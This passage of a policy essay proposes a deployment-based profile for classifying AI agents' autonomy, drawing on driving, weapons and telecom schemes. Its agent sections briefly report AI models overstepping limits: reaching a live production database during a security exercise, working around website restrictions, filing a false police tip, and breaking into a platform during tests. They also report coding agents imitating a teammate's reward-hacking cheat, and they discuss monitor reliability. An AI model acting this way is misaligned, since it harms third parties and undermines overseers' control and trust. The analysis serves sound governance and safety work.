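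In a separate case, customers sued Tesla over its claims that its cars could drive themselves. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. That reason has no bearing on whether the statement was true. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360 reports in *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

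The 2025 decision treats Autopilot as driver assistance, which is why the name was misleading. It doesn't mean that Tesla gave regulators the wrong level. Widen and Koopman had pointed out this dilemma in 2021. If Tesla denied that it was building a Level 4 feature, its marketing misled customers.

Lawmakers can make a low classification less attractive. The US crash-reporting order also covers Level 2, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by choosing that level. In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended making it a crime to use terms such as "self-driving" for unauthorised vehicles, or to confuse drivers about whether they need to pay attention. They also wanted a clear commercial advantage for companies whose cars are safe without monitoring. Immunity for the user-in-charge may provide one, since buyers would presumably pay more for a car that lets them stop watching the road.

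### Secrecy about weapons reviews

The exemptions from senior review give developers an incentive to label a weapon semi-autonomous or defensive, but that isn't evidence that any developer has chosen a label improperly.

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first came out, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The military may not have been developing any weapons that required it, or developers may have designed or described their weapons to avoid review. An outsider would need to see the exemption records to tell which explanation is right.

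Officials became less open after the directive's 2023 update. Over several months that year, they repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had been or would be reviewed. A spokesperson said the department was "always evaluating potential systems" to decide which reviews they need, but could not comment on particular weapons. Another official said the new process had started and its stricter requirements were "being put into practice", but that the details were classified.

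Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, described a new working group that developers could consult about whether their weapon needed review. The group gives developers a second opinion on the weapon's classification, but it is part of the department.

The officials gave no explicit reason for their silence. Secrecy about a particular weapon is easy to justify, since an enemy could use the information to prepare. Withholding a yearly count of reviews, exemptions and waivers is harder to justify, because the count would reveal much less and would let Congress and the public see whether the senior review is ever used.

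### Level 4 as a goal for telecom operators

Telecom operators have the opposite incentive, because a higher level brings good publicity and no new duties. Several operators publicly promised to reach Level 4 by 2025, and they can announce certificates for single scenarios even when most of their work is at a lower level.

There is some evidence that operators assess themselves generously. Globe's own score for radio faults was 0.18 higher than the one its reviewer accepted, but they mainly disagreed about what counts as working from a business goal, so Globe may have misunderstood the question. Qian Bing warned that without outside review every operator would reach Level 4, but this was a prediction and doesn't show that any operator had cheated. TM Forum responded to the general problem by checking operators' evidence, and it presents the levels as a way to find improvements rather than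 as a contest.

If a regulator attached duties to Level 4, operators might argue for a lower level. An operator whose engineers review high-risk repairs can call its network Level 4 today, but it could then claim Level 3 because people still share the decisions.

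## What a taxonomy for general AI agents needs

The driving, telecom and weapons schemes each cover a known job, so the people who write the categories can list the parts of that job and decide who does each one. A general-purpose AI agent has no fixed job. In one afternoon it might answer a customer's email, rewrite billing software and book a flight. Its work has no equivalent of the road types and speed limits that can define where a self-driving car operates. Its user can widen its permissions with one click, and it can pass work to other agents that the user has never heard of.

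Anyone who classifies such an agent therefore has to establish facts that the older schemes could take for granted. Eight questions cover most of them:

1. Which deployment is it?
2. Which tools and data may the agent use?
3. Who sets its goal?
4. Which actions need approval?
5. How harmful are its actions, and can anyone reverse them?
6. Who must respond to a failure, and how fast?
7. What may the agent delegate, and to whom?
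8. Which changes require a new classification?

### The deployment as the unit

A deployment is one installation of an agent at one organisation, with a particular model, instructions, tools and settings. Deployments are better to classify than models because the same model can summarise old reports for one company and send payments for another. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) instead assesses models for capabilities that include "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously. Tests of that ability can identify models that need extra caution, but they don't show what a customer will connect a model to.

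One objection is that a popular model may have far more deployments than any authority could examine, and a defect in the model affects all of them at once. This is a good reason to regulate models as well, and a reason to include the exact model version in each deployment's record, so that companies can check whether a newly discovered defect affects them, as car owners do in a recall.

Users change permissions during the day, so software has to save the settings each time. A form that someone fills in once a year would quickly be out of date.

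### Tools and data as the operational domain

An agent's closest equivalent to a car's operational design domain is the set of tools it may use and the data it may read or change. The potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The record should distinguish reading data from changing it, and test systems from live ones.

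A list of an agent's tools is not very informative when one of them can do almost anything. An agent with a web browser could shop, publish or apply for a loan. For such tools, the record also needs to list the websites and accounts the agent can reach and the amount it can spend.

The declared domain may also differ from the real one. Android Authority, a technology site, describes a security exercise in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator left the model Claude with a live connection. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and, in the most serious case, got into a company's production database. An agent may also get around a limit that was declared correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, though with minimal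 real-world impact.

The record should distinguish limits that software enforces from instructions that an agent might not follow. In AISI's own tests, agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its response, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of the tests.

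### Goals, approvals and harm

A company can't tell whether an agent has exceeded its task unless it knows what the task was and who chose it. It isn't always clear who chose the task, because people and the agent may each decide part of it. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). People had set the broad goal, but the model chose this specific task.

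Knowing who set an agent's goal doesn't show how dangerous the agent is. In the security exercises that reached real companies, Anthropic found that its models pursued only the exercises people had given them, and in some cases tried to stop. The entry is still useful because it records who is responsible for the task and how much of it the agent had to work out.

The record needs to list which kinds of action require approval, who gives it, and what happens if that person doesn't answer. Because no list of actions will be complete, a company could require approval for everything it hasn't listed as safe, but its reviewer might then get more requests than she can check. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

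Harm and reversibility determine which actions most need approval, and both depend on the circumstances. A company can restore a deleted record if it has a backup, but it can't unsend an email to 3,000 customers. Rating each action separately can also miss the worst outcomes. An agent's job may include looking up a customer's medical history and sending email, but an agent that can do both can leak the history. The rating should cover everything the agent could do with its combined permissions, which will involve some guesswork.

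### Who responds to a failure

The record should name the person or team that has to respond, how they will find out, and how much time they have. It should also cover outsiders affected by the failure. Fortune reports that the Philadelphia police learned of the July tip only in October, when Anthropic told them. Their website had marked it as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but a more convincing tip might have misled an investigation for weeks.

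Naming a person in the record can make things worse if nobody could do what it requires of them. A faulty command can corrupt a database in under a second, which is too fast for an engineer to stop by watching, so an engineer given that duty is there mainly to take the blame. Software has to block the command, and the engineer's duty should begin when the alarm goes off.

Any plan for stopping an agent also depends on the agent complying. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that bars its models from resisting shutdown. That would help wherever those models are deployed, but stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between tables may leave both tables wrong. It needs something like a car's minimal risk condition, which for a database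 could mean undoing the unfinished change and cancelling the agent's password.

### Work passed to other agents

An agent's user can be another AI. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. This means an agent's action can be approved without any person approving it. To prevent this, the record should identify the person at the start of the chain, the agents that may receive work, and the permissions they receive. By default, an agent shouldn't be able to give another agent more access than it has itself, and an action that needs a person's approval should still need it after delegation.

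A chain of delegation may run through several companies, none of which can see all of it. A company could forbid its agent to delegate to outside agents, but it would lose access to some useful services.

Restricting permissions also doesn't stop agents from copying each other's bad behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested teams of coding agents on problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One model never cheated, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates could be very different for other models and tasks. But the result is a good reason for a taxonomy to record whose work an agent can read as well as which agents it can instruct.

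### Reclassification after updates

An agent's classification can become wrong as soon as its tools or model change. A new tool may let it do things that nobody considered when they wrote the list of approvals. A new model can also make the classification wrong, even if the tools and permissions stay the same. Many companies use a second AI model to monitor an agent and block harmful actions, and a monitor that reliably caught the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

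Developers update agents so often that a full review each time would delay urgent security fixes. The US weapons directive requires a new review only when a change goes beyond what officials approved. For agents, a full review could be triggered by a new model, a new tool, access to a new kind of data, or the removal of an approval step. Other updates could get a shorter check. The triggers need to be this specific because developers have a reason to call every update minor.

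### A coding agent with a live customer database

An online shop with 200,000 customers uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. An engineer asks the agent to fix a fault that charged 3,000 customers twice. The agent has to correct the code and then the customers' records in the live database. Each corrected record triggers a refund.

With the "ask first" setting, the agent waits for the engineer to approve any command that would change live data, but with automatic approval it runs these commands without waiting. The engineer can switch between the two at any time, and the model and tools stay the same.

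| Item | Ask first | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Billing maintenance at the shop, with the model version and settings on file | Same, plus who changed the setting and when |
| Tools and data | Can edit code, run tests, and read and change customer records | Same |
| Goal | The engineer sets it, and the agent chooses the steps | Same |
| Approval | Needed for every change to live data, and no answer means no | Not needed |
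| Harm and reversibility | Wrong refunds, if the engineer approves a bad command. Backups restore records but not money | The same harm, or deleted records, possibly hours before anyone notices |
| Response to failure | The engineer, who is at her desk | Nobody, unless the shop puts someone on call |
| Delegation | Helper agents can read live data, but changes need the engineer's approval | Helper agents can change live data too |
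| Reclassification | After a new model or tool, or when the engineer changes the setting | Same |

The two profiles call for different duties, which a regulator could impose or a large customer could write into a contract.

Under "ask first", the shop's main duty is to make the approval meaningful. It would have to appoint someone who understands the database and show her each command, the number of records it would change and a few examples of those records. If the agent's command would change 3,400 records, she can see that this is 400 too many and reject it. The shop would also have to log her decisions and make sure that the agent's database password doesn't allow changes without her approval, because otherwise the agent could ignore the setting.

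With automatic approval, the engineer may be at home when the agent runs the same faulty command, so the duties have to limit the damage. A manager would have to authorise the setting in advance. Software would have to block deletions, hold all refunds until morning and limit how many records the agent can change. The shop would also need a backup that the agent can't reach, and someone on call who can restore the database within, say, 30 minutes of an alarm.

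If the shop limits the agent to 100 records per command, the agent can still change 3,400 by running 34 commands. A limit of 100 records per night would prevent that, but the agent would then need a month to correct 3,000 records. It would be better for the agent to correct 100 records overnight and for the engineer to check them in the morning before she approves the rest. This is slower, but a mistake affects at most 100 customers, and none of them will have received a wrong refund yet.

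### One number, a profile or both

A single number is easy to remember and to put in a law. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the shop's agent is closest to Level 4 under "ask first" and Level 5 with automatic approval, so the number changes when the engineer goes home. But with automatic approval, the agent would also be at about Level 5 if it worked on a copy of the database with invented customers, where it couldn't harm anyone.

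A profile with all eight items distinguishes these cases. It also meets three of the five conditions for an enforceable duty, because it names a responsible party, relies on observable facts and includes the conditions in which it applies. A law still has to provide the other two, an outside check and a penalty. A profile's weakness is its length. A buyer comparing ten products won't read ten profiles, and an authority with thousands of them needs some way to decide which to examine first.

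The third option is to work out a number from the profile using a published rule. For example, a deployment could be in tier 1 if the agent can't do lasting harm, tier 2 if it can but a person must approve every action that might cause such harm, and tier 3 if it can do such harm without approval.

| Deployment | Closest level on Feng and colleagues' scale | Tier based on the profile |
|---|---|---|
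| Automatic approval, invented customers | 5 | 1 |
| Ask first, live database | 4 | 2 |
| Automatic approval, live database | 5 | 3 |

This rule depends on the most harmful thing the agent could do, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for it, although they can in the telecom scores. With the nightly limit and the hold on refunds, the shop could argue that its agent no longer belongs in tier 3. That is a useful incentive if the limits work, but someone has to test them.

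A number backed by a profile is probably the best of the three, provided that the profile determines the duties and the number is used only to sort cases. However, people may quote the number alone, as they often do with driving levels.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level "and no higher". The certifier would then run its own tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate, for instance before passing work to the agent.

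"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If not, a user approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4, and gets more involved in each round until the agent succeeds.

This test is a seriously flawed basis for a maximum level because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well. An incompetent agent that never asks for permission would fail the first round and could end up with a lower level than a competent agent with the same freedom, even though the incompetent one is more dangerous. The autonomy case might reveal the problem.

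The proposal also fits products better than deployments. The shop's agent can run with automatic approval, so it would presumably be certified at Level 5 under both settings. Feng and colleagues give a new database tool as an example of a change that can invalidate a certificate. The shop connected the database, but under the proposal the developer applies for renewal.

They suggest three kinds of certifier: government agencies such as AISI, nonprofits such as the evaluator METR, and companies. AISI has relevant experience, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes it as "not seeking to mandate requirements" for leading developers. It could still offer voluntary certificates. A nonprofit would be more independent of the industry than a commercial certifier but could test only the agents developers chose to submit. A company could hire enough testers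 to meet demand but would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid its fees. A government could reduce this problem by licensing private certifiers and repeating a sample of their tests.

Any certifier would need a lot of staff and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers who evaluate leading models are already struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing. Testing can also be dangerous. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety tests. Vaid's results suggest that testing agents one at a time would miss some of what agents do in groups.

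Certificates would be more useful if they covered narrower claims. A certifier could establish that none of the methods it tried can bypass a product's approval setting, that the stop button works, and that helper agents don't gain extra permissions. The shop could rely on those findings in its own profile, and an inspector would only have to check how the shop had set up the product.

### The case for rules without levels

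Some rules need no autonomy scale because they base duties on an agent's use and the harm it could do. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems, and Microsoft's policies are similar. Microsoft's terms for business customers impose the same duties, such as strong controls on inputs and outputs, whether an application acts "autonomously or with varying levels of human intervention". Microsoft says its internal standard for responsible AI adds safeguards for riskier uses and separates developers' responsibilities from those of deployers.

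This view has considerable merit. The public has an interest in preventing harm, and an unsupervised agent that only does sums harms nobody. If duties depend on risk, a company also can't escape them just by adding an approval button. Feng and colleagues give a supporting example. A safety framework might treat an agent that can earn money by itself as more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval to do so, but the risks are similar if the user can approve with one click.

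A rule based only on an agent's use can miss its risk. The shop's agent maintains billing software under both settings, so such a rule would impose the same duties whether an engineer checks every change or everyone has gone home. A rule based on risk could distinguish the two settings, but only if the assessor finds out which actions need approval, what happens when nobody answers and who responds to a failure. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly accounts for this by listing the level of autonomy alongside risk and context.

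The argument against levels is therefore a convincing reason not to base duties on a number, but it doesn't remove the need for a profile. A regulator who accepted it could require profiles only for agents that can do lasting harm, and attach duties directly to the profile's entries. For example, any company whose agent can change live customer records without approval would have to keep someone on call and maintain a backup that the agent can't reach.
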